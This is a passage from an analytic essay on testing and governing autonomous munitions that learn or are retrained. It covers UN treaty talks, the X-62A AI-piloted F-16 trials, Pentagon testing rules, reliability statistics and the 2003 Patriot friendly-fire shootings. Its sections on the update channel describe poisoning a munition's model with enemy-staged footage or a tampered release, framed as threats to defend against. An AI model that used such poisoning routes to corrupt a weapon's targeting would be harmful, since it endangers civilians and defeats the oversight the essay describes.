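The Review Conference in November was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night. Around 2 a.m. on November 21, it would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty, and the article reflects that, but Jurist's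 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same outcome. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should bind them. This process is therefore unlikely to produce a binding rule on weapons that learn until at least 2028.

### Where governments stand

The United States went into the conference in favour of voluntary norms. Like Russia, it argues that existing law is enough. In a 2018 working paper, it also argued that autonomy in weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Varella (2026), reporting for a disarmament group in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, wrote that at the March 2026 session the United States would not accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The difference matters in practice for learning weapons, because a commander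 can exercise judgement and care when deciding to launch a munition that will adapt in flight, but it is much harder to claim control over how it changes after launch.

Russia agrees that human control is important and wants each state to choose its form. Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control create no new legal standard and don't require constant human control at every phase of use. On the other side, Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

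France and China have addressed self-modification more directly. In an April 2021 opinion, the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined them partly by their ability to change their own rules of operation, especially those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. China's 2018 position paper for the CCW talks listed five features of the weapons it covered. One was "evolution", meaning that a device learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

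These are in a sense strong positions against online learning, but no fielded lethal weapon is publicly known to change its own parameters, so a state that objects only to weapons that do gives up nothing it has. The Chinese definition also requires that a weapon be impossible to stop once started, which excludes almost anything an army would buy. Neither definition covers munitions with frozen models that choose their own targets.

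British policy relies on process. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers a system's whole life, so it also applies to changes made in service.

### Critics for whom freezing is not enough

The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, and it sees learning as only one source of unpredictability. In a paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2019) traced the problem to the user not knowing which specific target the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. The user of a frozen munition doesn't know these things either. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military education site Grounded Curiosity, notes that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable because its behaviour depends on its surroundings. Machine learning makes a weapon more unpredictable, and learning during use increases this further.

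In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC renewed their call to ban weapons whose operators cannot predict the outcome, whether the cause lies in the design or arises during use, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ban would also cover weapons that target people.

The ICRC's argument for the second ban depends little on test scores. Its August working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops, but it looks the same throughout. A model could recognise buses perfectly and still be unable to tell when one is a lawful target. People are even harder to classify, since a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is protected, and the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons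 aimed at people would not risk breaking the law.

It therefore proposes limiting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships, which remain military whatever they are doing. Earlier UN drafts included this restriction, but it had been removed by July 2026. Under it, the example munition could attack tanks if its model were frozen and there were strict limits on where and when it was used. A version that hunts infantry would be prohibited however much it was tested.

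Russia concludes instead that autonomous weapons can reduce harm and need no new prohibitions. That could be true of a munition that hits a tank more precisely than artillery would, but it doesn't address the point about the bus.

### Retraining and soldiers

Advocates of adaptation reply to nearly all of these objections that armies already accept change after approval. An engineer who retrains a frozen model over a weekend may alter its behaviour more than an adaptive munition could alter its own in an hour of flight, and the retrained model can forget old cases and absorb poisoned data in the same way. Armies also send soldiers to war who learn constantly, and don't make them repeat basic training because a week at the front has changed how they see threats.

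The comparison with soldiers is the less convincing half of the argument. If a soldier draws a bad lesson, his sergeant may notice and correct it, and the soldier can explain afterwards what he thought he saw. He also has legal duties of his own. The UN draft states that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". An army can give a soldier latitude partly because a court can try him if he abuses it.

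Retraining is a better comparison, and it narrows the case against learning after deployment considerably. Opponents who accept software updates can't object to change itself, only to changes that take effect before anyone has tested them. A version that an engineer retrains over a weekend goes through a test range before it is fielded, at least if the army allows enough time for testing.

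## The case for repeated testing and controlled updates

Replacing a model often is a compromise between certifying it once and letting it learn in flight. The model stays frozen during each mission, engineers retrain it on data the army has gathered since the last version, and testers check the new version before crews load it. Supporters of this approach accept that frozen models go out of date and that nobody should launch an untested one, so they need tests quick enough to repeat. Testing each new version in this way throughout a system's life is usually called continuous test and evaluation.

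Officials then have to approve both a particular version of the example munition and the process engineers will use to replace it. That process covers where the images come from, which tests a new version must pass, and how big a change can be before it goes back to senior officials. Later versions with smaller changes then don't have to wait for everyone who approved the first. US regulators already accept plans of this kind for some medical devices. But a team can follow an approved process exactly and still produce a worse model, so the approval is only as reliable as the tests the process requires.

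### From field footage to a tested version

Each cycle of testing and updating starts with footage from the field. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), calls it "a certainty" that models in use will meet conditions missing from their training data. It concludes that aircraft and other platforms must record sensor data in a form that developers can train on, and send it back. Some self-driving cars limit the amount of data by saving only the moments when the driver and the software disagree. An army could do the same by running the munition's model on reconnaissance drones that carry no warhead and saving the frames where an analyst disagrees with the model's label. This would catch a tractor labelled as a tank, but not a decoy that fools both the model and the analyst.

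People then label the footage, and their mistakes can do lasting harm. If someone labels a truck as a tank, the model learns the wrong thing, and if the test images contain the same mistake, testing won't reveal the model's error. A second person who labels the images independently will catch most mistakes.

Retraining can change more than engineers intend. DoD's manual on operational testing warns that the same training data can produce different models on different runs, so the new version is not simply the old one plus a correction. Suppose the old version mislabels 600 of 10,000 test images and the new one mislabels 500. Accuracy has risen from 94 to 95 percent. But the new version may have corrected 220 old mistakes and made 120 new ones:

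600 − 220 + 120 = 500

If 90 of those 120 are buses that the model now labels as armoured vehicles, the new version has a better score but is more dangerous to bus passengers. Testers will catch this in regression testing only if they compare the versions image by image. The manual mentions a suitable method, differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs and treats disagreements as possible faults. At 100 images a second, a computer can process 10,000 in under two minutes.

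Test images become a less reliable measure of accuracy with repeated use. Suppose a team trains 20 candidate versions, each with a true accuracy of 95 percent, tests them all on the same 400 images and submits the highest scorer. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 97 percent on average, by chance. The independent test set described earlier guards against this, and under the manual it should grow over time and include unfamiliar examples. Even then, testers gradually reveal the test set if they report exactly which images a version failed.

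Simulation and range trials test the whole munition for faults. Engineers can first run its software on an ordinary computer in a simulated battlefield, which would reveal a tracker that wrongly stays locked on a tractor. Connecting the munition's own computer to the simulation reveals delays and errors from compressing the model. A range flight adds the real camera, vibration, dust and low sun, but engineers seldom have time to fly in more than a small sample of the conditions.

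The army can then release the new version to a few units before the rest. Suppose crews load it on 200 of the 4,000 munitions, and it has a fault that shows up in 1 strike in 50. If people observe all 200 strikes, the chance that they see the fault at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. If drones film only 50 strikes, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A fault may kill people on a bus who never agreed to take part in a trial, so the army has good reason to begin where there are few civilians, although strikes there also provide the least evidence of how the new version handles buses.

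The army needs to be able to reverse an update if the new version performs badly, so engineers keep the previous version and its test records for crews to reinstall. At 200 munitions a day, reversing the trial release takes one day and reversing a full release takes 20. Storing both versions on the munition and letting the crew choose before launch would be faster, but crews would occasionally choose the wrong one. Reverting also restores whatever weakness prompted the update.

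Few public figures show how long the whole cycle takes, and none appear to cover a targeting model in a munition. Engineers on the Angry Kitten jamming pod needed about a day to make a change and flight-test it. Lockheed Martin took three months to integrate and ground-test its latest system for generating AI pilots on a research jet, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Updating a munition's image model should be easier than putting a new AI pilot in a fighter, since the camera and chip stay the same. But a munition's engineers, unlike a jammer's, often can't tell from the next flight whether a change worked.

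### AI pilots revised between flights

That research jet, the X-62A, provides the best public record of people revising an AI quickly while it controls a dangerous machine. It is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme, AI agents first learned to dogfight in simulators, where they beat human pilots five times out of five. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the agents had not yet learned the safety rules that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. An agent with a perfect record in simulation could therefore still fly in ways that would wreck a real aircraft.

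Developers loaded AI agents into the X-62A jet in early December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that moving from simulated dogfights to real flight took less than three years. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how teams used software simulation and then simulation with the real hardware before live flights. The agents flew the jet 12 times between December 1 and 16, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). Two programmes shared those flights, with DARPA's agents dogfighting simulated opponents at close range and the Air Force Research Laboratory's agents fighting a simulated adversary beyond visual range.

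The X-62A made more flights in April 2023, then spent two weeks that September flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres to build confidence before moving to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour.

The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time, or about 4,800 lines a flight, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Engineers sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air. However, lines of code are a poor measure of change in a learned model, because retraining can alter every parameter without changing any code. Some of the 100,000 lines may also have been ordinary software around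 the AI.

Two pilots in the cockpit monitored the jet and switched between agents. They could disengage the AI through a separate control but never had to during the dogfights. Officials declined to say how often the AI won. The public evidence is therefore about whether the team could revise the agents safely, and it doesn't show whether each revision made them better at fighting.

The X-62A experiment supports revising a weapon's AI every few days during testing much better than it supports releasing new versions to crews that quickly. The X-62A's pilots could take over if a new version flew badly. On a test range, a safety officer with a radio could do something similar for the example munition, but nobody can once it is out of contact over a battlefield.

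The tests also left out much of what makes war difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* notes that the aircraft flew without real-world sensors, contested surroundings or uncooperative adversaries. Later work has begun to address the lack of sensors. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, with a T-38 training jet as a target. A parallel programme tested another supplier's agent and stronger safety rules to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users.

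Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, trusted the work enough to fly aboard the X-62A on May 2, 2024, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. The service has since modified other F-16s for AI control at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, under its VENOM programme. Test pilots began flying the modified jets in June 2026 to check that they worked, and the first tests with an AI agent in control came a month later, according to Stassis (2026) in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*. Pilots also stayed in the cockpit during the AI tests.

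### What the Pentagon's rules require

The Air Force traditionally tested weapons in two separate phases, developmental and operational, and sent a weapon that failed either one back to the engineers. The summary of the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found no clear line between these phases for AI. It called for testing throughout a system's life, and for fielded systems to carry instruments that record changes in their performance.

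The study also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI, and had not given the work enough money or specialists. It had added the few AI examples the committee knew of, such as Project Maven, to existing programmes after fielding, outside the normal procurement process. "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E," one speaker told the committee. These findings date from 2023, and the written rules have changed considerably since.

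DoD's manual, in force since December 2024, requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue after fielding. Programme managers must set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs new operational tests. Test plans must state how often developers train the model and whether they do so during test events. This matters because a single score from tests of three versions may not describe any of them. Testers must also make it possible to detect "data drift" in good time. For the munition, that means noticing that the vehicles it meets no longer look like the ones in its training images.

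The manual doesn't specify how often to test or how large a change requires a retest. A programme could set a useful trigger for the munition, such as analysts disagreeing with the model on more than 3 percent of vehicles in a week, or it could call for retests only "as required", which might never lead to one.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, the method used to train the munition's image model. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers commonly train air-combat agents with reinforcement learning, so the manual may not apply to some successors of the agents on the X-62A. The department plans to extend the manual to generative AI and reinforcement learning once methods for testing them mature.

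The newest rules are in DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. It took effect on September 8. Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) concentrated on the instruction's rules for AI-written code, including human approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction is much broader, and it favours frequent updates and continuous testing instead of a final check.

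It covers software embedded in weapons, although it doesn't mention weapons by name. It applies to "all software throughout its lifecycle" and expressly includes firmware (the software built into a device) and embedded systems. Software that the department funds from research and prototype budgets is exempt until it moves into procurement or operational use. A separate clause covers every "AI-enabled capability", which would include a model's parameters even if a lawyer argued that they are numbers, not software. Staff must define measurable benchmarks for each capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. As with the monitoring duty in Directive 3000.09, an army whose munitions fly in radio silence can meet this monitoring requirement only if it applies to the fleet as a whole.

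The instruction makes frequent deployment the main way to refine requirements, which suits office software better than munitions. Clerks soon complain if a payroll program lacks something they need. If a munition's requirements omit "do not attack harvesters", its users may discover the omission only after it attacks one. The instruction also requires operational tests in realistic mission environments, so a careful programme could do most of its refining on a test range.

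The instruction tells departments to delegate decisions to the "lowest practical level", whereas Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons. These rules are compatible if a small team releases routine versions and sends senior officials only those that "substantially differ" from the approved one. However, the directive does not clearly define a substantial difference, and the instruction cites neither the directive nor the manual on testing AI. A programme manager therefore has to work out from all three documents whether a new version needs another senior review.

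NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop standard methods for testing AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). That period ended in early October, so more guidance may exist by now, but the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate".

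### Missing footage and stored munitions

The Air Force study mostly concerned aircraft, which usually land with their recordings, but the example munition destroys its own. A second drone may film a munition as it hits a tractor, but from a different position, so it doesn't capture the images that led the model to choose the tractor. Engineers can reconstruct the approach and film similar tractors from the same direction, though they have to guess the light, the dust and the exact angle.

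Filmed strikes are also an unrepresentative sample, because armies film where they have spare drones and when the weather allows flying. If spare drones become scarce, reports of mistaken attacks will fall even if the model is getting worse. Continuous testing needs a count of unobserved strikes as well as known errors.

Commercial tools for updating AI models mostly assume a constant, fast connection to the devices running them. The National Academies expected this assumption to fail in most Air Force operations, especially in a crisis. They proposed retraining and retesting some models close to the front, with trained people and computers there, and sending the updates back to a central system later. Local retraining would deliver corrections sooner, but a unit that is losing vehicles every day will be tempted to cut the tests short. Ten units that retrain separately will also produce ten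 different models for the central testers to review.

A simpler problem is that someone has to reach stored munitions to update them. If a new version arrives every 24 days and crews need 20 days to install it everywhere, the whole stock carries the same version for only about four days in each cycle. Crews therefore need to know which version each munition carries and what tests that version passed. Otherwise, a crew whose munitions carry different versions could repeat the mistake from the Red Flag exercise and fail to use a correction it already has.

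The army could avoid opening crates by having crews load the model from a tablet just before launch, along with the map and the target area. The stock would then be up to date as soon as the crews had the new file. But tablets near the front would then be able to change any munition's model, and the enemy will eventually capture some of those tablets.

### The update channel as a way in

Anyone who can install a model on the munition can change what it attacks. An enemy who gets a bad model into the army's update system could have it installed, with the army's approval, on all 4,000 munitions, whereas poisoning one munition's training in flight corrupts only that munition.

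The standard protection is a digital signature. After testing, a release office uses a secret key to compute a code from the model file. The munition holds the matching public key and rejects any file whose code fails the check, so a soldier with a captured tablet can't install his own model. The signature shows who released the file but not whether the model is good, so it can't reveal that a model was trained on footage the enemy staged. It also doesn't protect against a stolen secret key or a dishonest employee in the release office.

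Signatures also complicate returning to an earlier version. An old version with a known weakness still has a valid signature, so an enemy could try to reinstall it. Engineers can prevent this by making the munition reject any version number lower than the current one, but this also stops the army from reinstalling an earlier version. One solution is to release the old model again under a new, higher number, after a fresh decision that it is safer than the version it replaces.

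DoW's instruction requires departments to protect their automated systems for building and delivering software as critical infrastructure, keep a verifiable record of where each program came from, and have testers attack the delivery systems as well as the finished software. The manual on testing AI adds data poisoning to the threats that live-fire testing must include. For an onboard model, testers could try to slip staged footage into the training data and see whether anyone notices before release.

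The manufacturer could also be a source of unauthorized changes. NSPM-11 bars vendors from making unapproved changes, and it requires contract terms to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to make them, or to disable or degrade a system. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, describe this as a demand for no "kill switches". The manufacturer could still retrain the munition's model and submit a new version for approval. But it probably couldn't be the only holder of the signing key, because it could then change the model without approval, even if it had promised not to. A key held by the government, or a system that requires signatures from both, would meet the rule more easily.

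The rule grew partly out of a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. It also reports that in August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

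The same worry applies to anyone who supplies image models for munitions, though the case didn't involve such models. Frequent retraining gives a supplier regular opportunities to change a weapon's behaviour, and an army that shuts the supplier out needs someone else who can retrain the model. Under DoD's manual, testers work with programme managers to obtain contractual access to the training data, trained parameters and training settings. With those, testers can check the developer's results, and a government laboratory or a rival firm might be able to produce the next version. An army that bought only the finished munition would have to keep using the old model or trust its supplier with the new one.

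## How much can testing before launch prove?

Whether a model is certified once or retested with every new version, someone has to decide how many trials are enough. Even a perfect test record proves less than most people would expect.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose the example munition approaches tractors on a test range and never attacks one. If it would attack a tractor with probability p on each approach, and the approaches are independent, the chance that it makes no mistake in n approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad munition can therefore pass by luck. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a munition with a failure rate of p would pass at most 5 percent of the time:

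(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below some small p, testers need roughly 3/p trials with no failures. One failure weakens the result a good deal. The munition that dived at 1 of 200 tractors has an observed failure rate of 0.5 percent, but testers can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 2.35 percent, or 1 in 43.

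Those figures cover a single set of conditions. The munition's grid has 720 combinations of conditions, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials in each, or 215,280 in total. Testers can reuse a munition that carries no explosive and breaks off its dives, but at 200 flights a day the programme would still last almost three years. With a new model version every few weeks, testers would never finish testing one version before the next replaced it.

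A good munition would also have trouble passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times better than required, it still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials, so it would fail the test in about 186 of the 720 combinations. Testers can allow one failure per combination, but then each combination needs 473 trials instead of 299.

Independent trials are harder to get than they seem. If testers fly at each of 10 tractors 30 times, they make 300 approaches but may have little more than 10 independent trials, because a model that recognises a tractor once will probably recognise it again. Ten independent trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26 percent.

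### Rates too low to measure

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone put image models in munitions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one computer fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 computers.

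Finding and fixing faults until a program meets the aviation requirement would also take too long. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed its first bugs. They extended the trend and calculated that the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The common faults turn up early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

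A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the repaired software for a long time without trouble. An army that retrains its model every few weeks must therefore rebuild much of its record of failure-free trials for each version.

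In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a zero-failure test for injuries would take only a few million miles.

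The same is true of weapons. Testers can measure how often a munition attacks a tractor it approaches, but they could never measure how often it kills a bystander per thousand hours of flight. Nobody requires munitions to meet the one-in-a-billion standard. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protecting against the enemy takes sophisticated technology, even though simple designs would better protect against the system's own faults.

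Butler and Finelli also allowed for an exception that fits munitions fairly well. If a system makes few decisions in use and each is quick to test, testers can measure even very low failure rates. In their example, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test needs 16 days of testing. The munition makes one decision to strike, and a computer can run its model on thousands of recorded approaches in an hour. But a person has to determine the right answer for each recording, and the recordings have to resemble battlefield conditions.

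### Counting what engineers already know

The zero-failure formula treats the munition as a black box about which nobody knows anything. Bayesian methods start from what engineers believed before the test and update that belief with the results. In a simple version, testers count their earlier evidence as worth b failure-free trials. After n new trials without failure, the probability that the failure rate is above p is

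(1 − p)^(b + n)

If the army treats its experience with the previous model as worth 200 trials, it needs 99 new trials instead of 299 to be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 1 in 100.

The 200 is hard to justify. An engineer needs a measure of how similar two programs are to carry trust from one to the next, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing one. They also showed that a test adds little when the requirement is extreme. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that the system will run another 1,000. To conclude that it will probably run for a million, the observer must have more or less believed that before the test.

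Retraining an image model can add new mistakes, so a retrained model is a poor candidate for generous credit based on the earlier version's test results. An engineer who has compared the two versions image by image has a stronger case for some credit than one who knows only that the same team built both.

The argument continued in December 2025 with *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list. It describes work on Kalra and Paddock's problem, examining how much failure-free driving can add to a claim that engineers could already make. Its author accepts that the usual assumption of unchanged conditions is normally wrong. The calculation is still a useful check on optimism, because evidence that can't support a claim under ideal assumptions won't support it in real conditions.

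### A result for one mix of conditions

Suppose the munition misidentifies vehicles 1 percent of the time in clear air and 20 percent of the time in smoke. Its overall error rate depends on the share of smoke, s:

error = (1 − s) × 1% + s × 20%

Suppose a model's error rate is 1 percent without smoke and 20 percent in smoke. If 10 percent of test flights have smoke, the overall error rate is 0.9 + 2.0 = 2.9 percent. If 60 percent of flights in battle have smoke, it is 0.4 + 12.0 = 12.4 percent, more than four times as high. More test flights with the same mix would only measure the 2.9 percent more precisely.

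Testers should report the error rates with and without smoke separately, so that a commander can recalculate the overall rate for any battle. They also need enough flights in each condition. A test of 300 flights with 10 percent smoke includes only 30 in smoke. If 6 of those go wrong, the true error rate in smoke could plausibly be from 8 to 39 percent, which puts the rate for the battle between 5 and 24 percent. Flying half of the 300 in smoke would narrow the range for smoke to about 14 to 27 percent. The best test mix therefore often differs from the expected battle, with extra flights where errors are common and where the stakes are high.

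This adjustment works only for recorded conditions. If the munition also struggles with wet mud on a hull, and nobody recorded which vehicles were muddy, the commander cannot adjust for a muddy spring. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that engineers had no way to test it in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Prediction is even harder when an enemy can choose how much smoke to make.

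### Copies that fail together

Two weapons can have the same failure rate of 1 in 100 but fail in very different patterns. If the first weapon's mistakes occur independently, 100 launches produce about one mistaken attack and hardly ever more than four. The second weapon makes no mistakes except that it always attacks a certain farm trailer, which is present on 1 percent of battlefields. An army could use it in 99 battles without a mistake, then lose every munition it launches in the next battle to trailers. Frozen copies of the same model are closer to the second weapon because they share every flaw.

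Shared errors matter most when an army uses one munition to check another. Suppose two munitions each make a mistake 1 time in 100 and must agree before either attacks. If their errors were independent, the rate would fall to 1 in 10,000. But two copies of one model viewing the same trailer from the same side will nearly always agree, so the rate stays close to 1 in 100.

Buying the second model from a different company helps less than one might hope. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of a program and the researchers ran a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that applies even if the teams never influence each other: some inputs are simply harder than others. Suppose one vehicle in ten is hard to identify, and each of two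 models gets the hard ones wrong 10 percent of the time and the rest always right. Each model has an error rate of 1 percent, but both fail together on

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of all vehicles, or 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the rate for independent errors.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best public evidence from war comes from Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Engineers wrote its classification rules by hand, but they stayed fixed in the field, much as a frozen model does. The system had been in service for about two decades when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But the batteries also shot down two allied aircraft,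 killing three people.

On the night of March 22, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, having classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's descent fitted the criteria in Patriot's computer, which were very broad because the programmers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification system, which should have answered a coded radio query, had probably lost power without warning the crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified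 the aircraft as its path changed. US Central Command found no negligence and described the shot as "perceived self-defense", as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported.

On April 2 a Patriot missile killed Lt. Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then made it too, and everyone involved grew more confident because the others agreed. One would expect systems with the same flaws to agree in this way.

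Accounts of the last step differ. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put their launchers on standby so that the automatic mode could not fire without a second check. In his account, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The track was false, produced by radar interference. If Hawley is right, a safeguard that the army had added within days, and presumably had little time to test, became part of the next accident.

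Tests had found most of Patriot's technical problem. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that operational tests had revealed the system's tendency to misclassify tracks, but software upgrades did not fully fix it and crews did not learn of it in training. The identification system had also performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing with the same complaint, and a former head of the operational test office who said the communications problems had appeared in tests in the early 1990s.

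These faults seemed tolerable because the Army expected operators to catch the software's mistakes, but Hawley found that no test had ever checked whether they could. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. A munition out of contact has no operator to rely on, but its designers may make similar assumptions about an onboard monitor or a crew's choice of search area.

Testing also focused too much on hitting missiles and too little on sparing friendly aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the Army had run only four operational tests of its newest interceptor, the PAC-3. Four successes out of four would rule out only failure rates above 53 percent. Even with 400 more shots at target missiles, the Army would have learned little about the risk to friendly aircraft, whose flights in Iraq outnumbered enemy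 missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

It is hard to say how bad Patriot was, because its rate of friendly fire can be measured per engagement or per sortie. Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries were against friendly aircraft, or 18 percent, which Hawley calls unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about 1 in 20,500. To rule out a rate that high beforehand, testers would have needed roughly 61,400 friendly sorties without an incident, about 50 percent more than in the whole campaign. No test programme could have measured the risk, but testing could and did reveal the fault behind it.

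The Army then rewrote much of the software and tested it again in 2006. Friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent," according to Hawley, an evaluator in the test. Even so, the request to release the new version mostly ignored the problems with operators and training.

### Acceptable risks and human crews

Defenders of frozen weapons can fairly reply that armies don't need proof of near-perfection. Directive 3000.09 calls for "acceptable levels" of failure, and officials accept risks with every weapon. That is reasonable if they know how large the risks are. Suppose each of 4,000 munitions passes five civilian vehicles before it finds a target. If testers have ruled out only failure rates above 1 in 100, the stock could make nearly 200 mistaken attacks without contradicting the test. If they have ruled out rates above 1 in 1,000, the figure is 20. An official who reads "no failures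 in 299 trials" may well approve a weapon that the same official would reject after reading that the result allows for up to 200 mistaken attacks.

Others argue that a weapon should be compared with whatever the army would use instead. People make these mistakes too. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the cruiser's crew shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 and nearly hit another aircraft, after an early volley of Houthi drones and missiles had added to the strain on them. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine might reduce the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often. An unguided shell has no means of distinguishing a tank from a bus, so a munition that is wrong 3 percent of the time may be the safer weapon to fire at a column of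 tanks on a road.

The strongest defence of imperfect weapons seems to be that they make fewer mistakes than human crews, but this needs evidence. Suppose human crews misidentify 2 percent of vehicles and the munition misidentifies 1 percent. Testers would need about 1,800 trials of each, in the same conditions, to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The comparison also depends on how the army uses the new weapon. If it sends munitions into villages where it would never have fired artillery, every mistaken attack is an additional one, because the alternative was no strike.

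### What simulation adds

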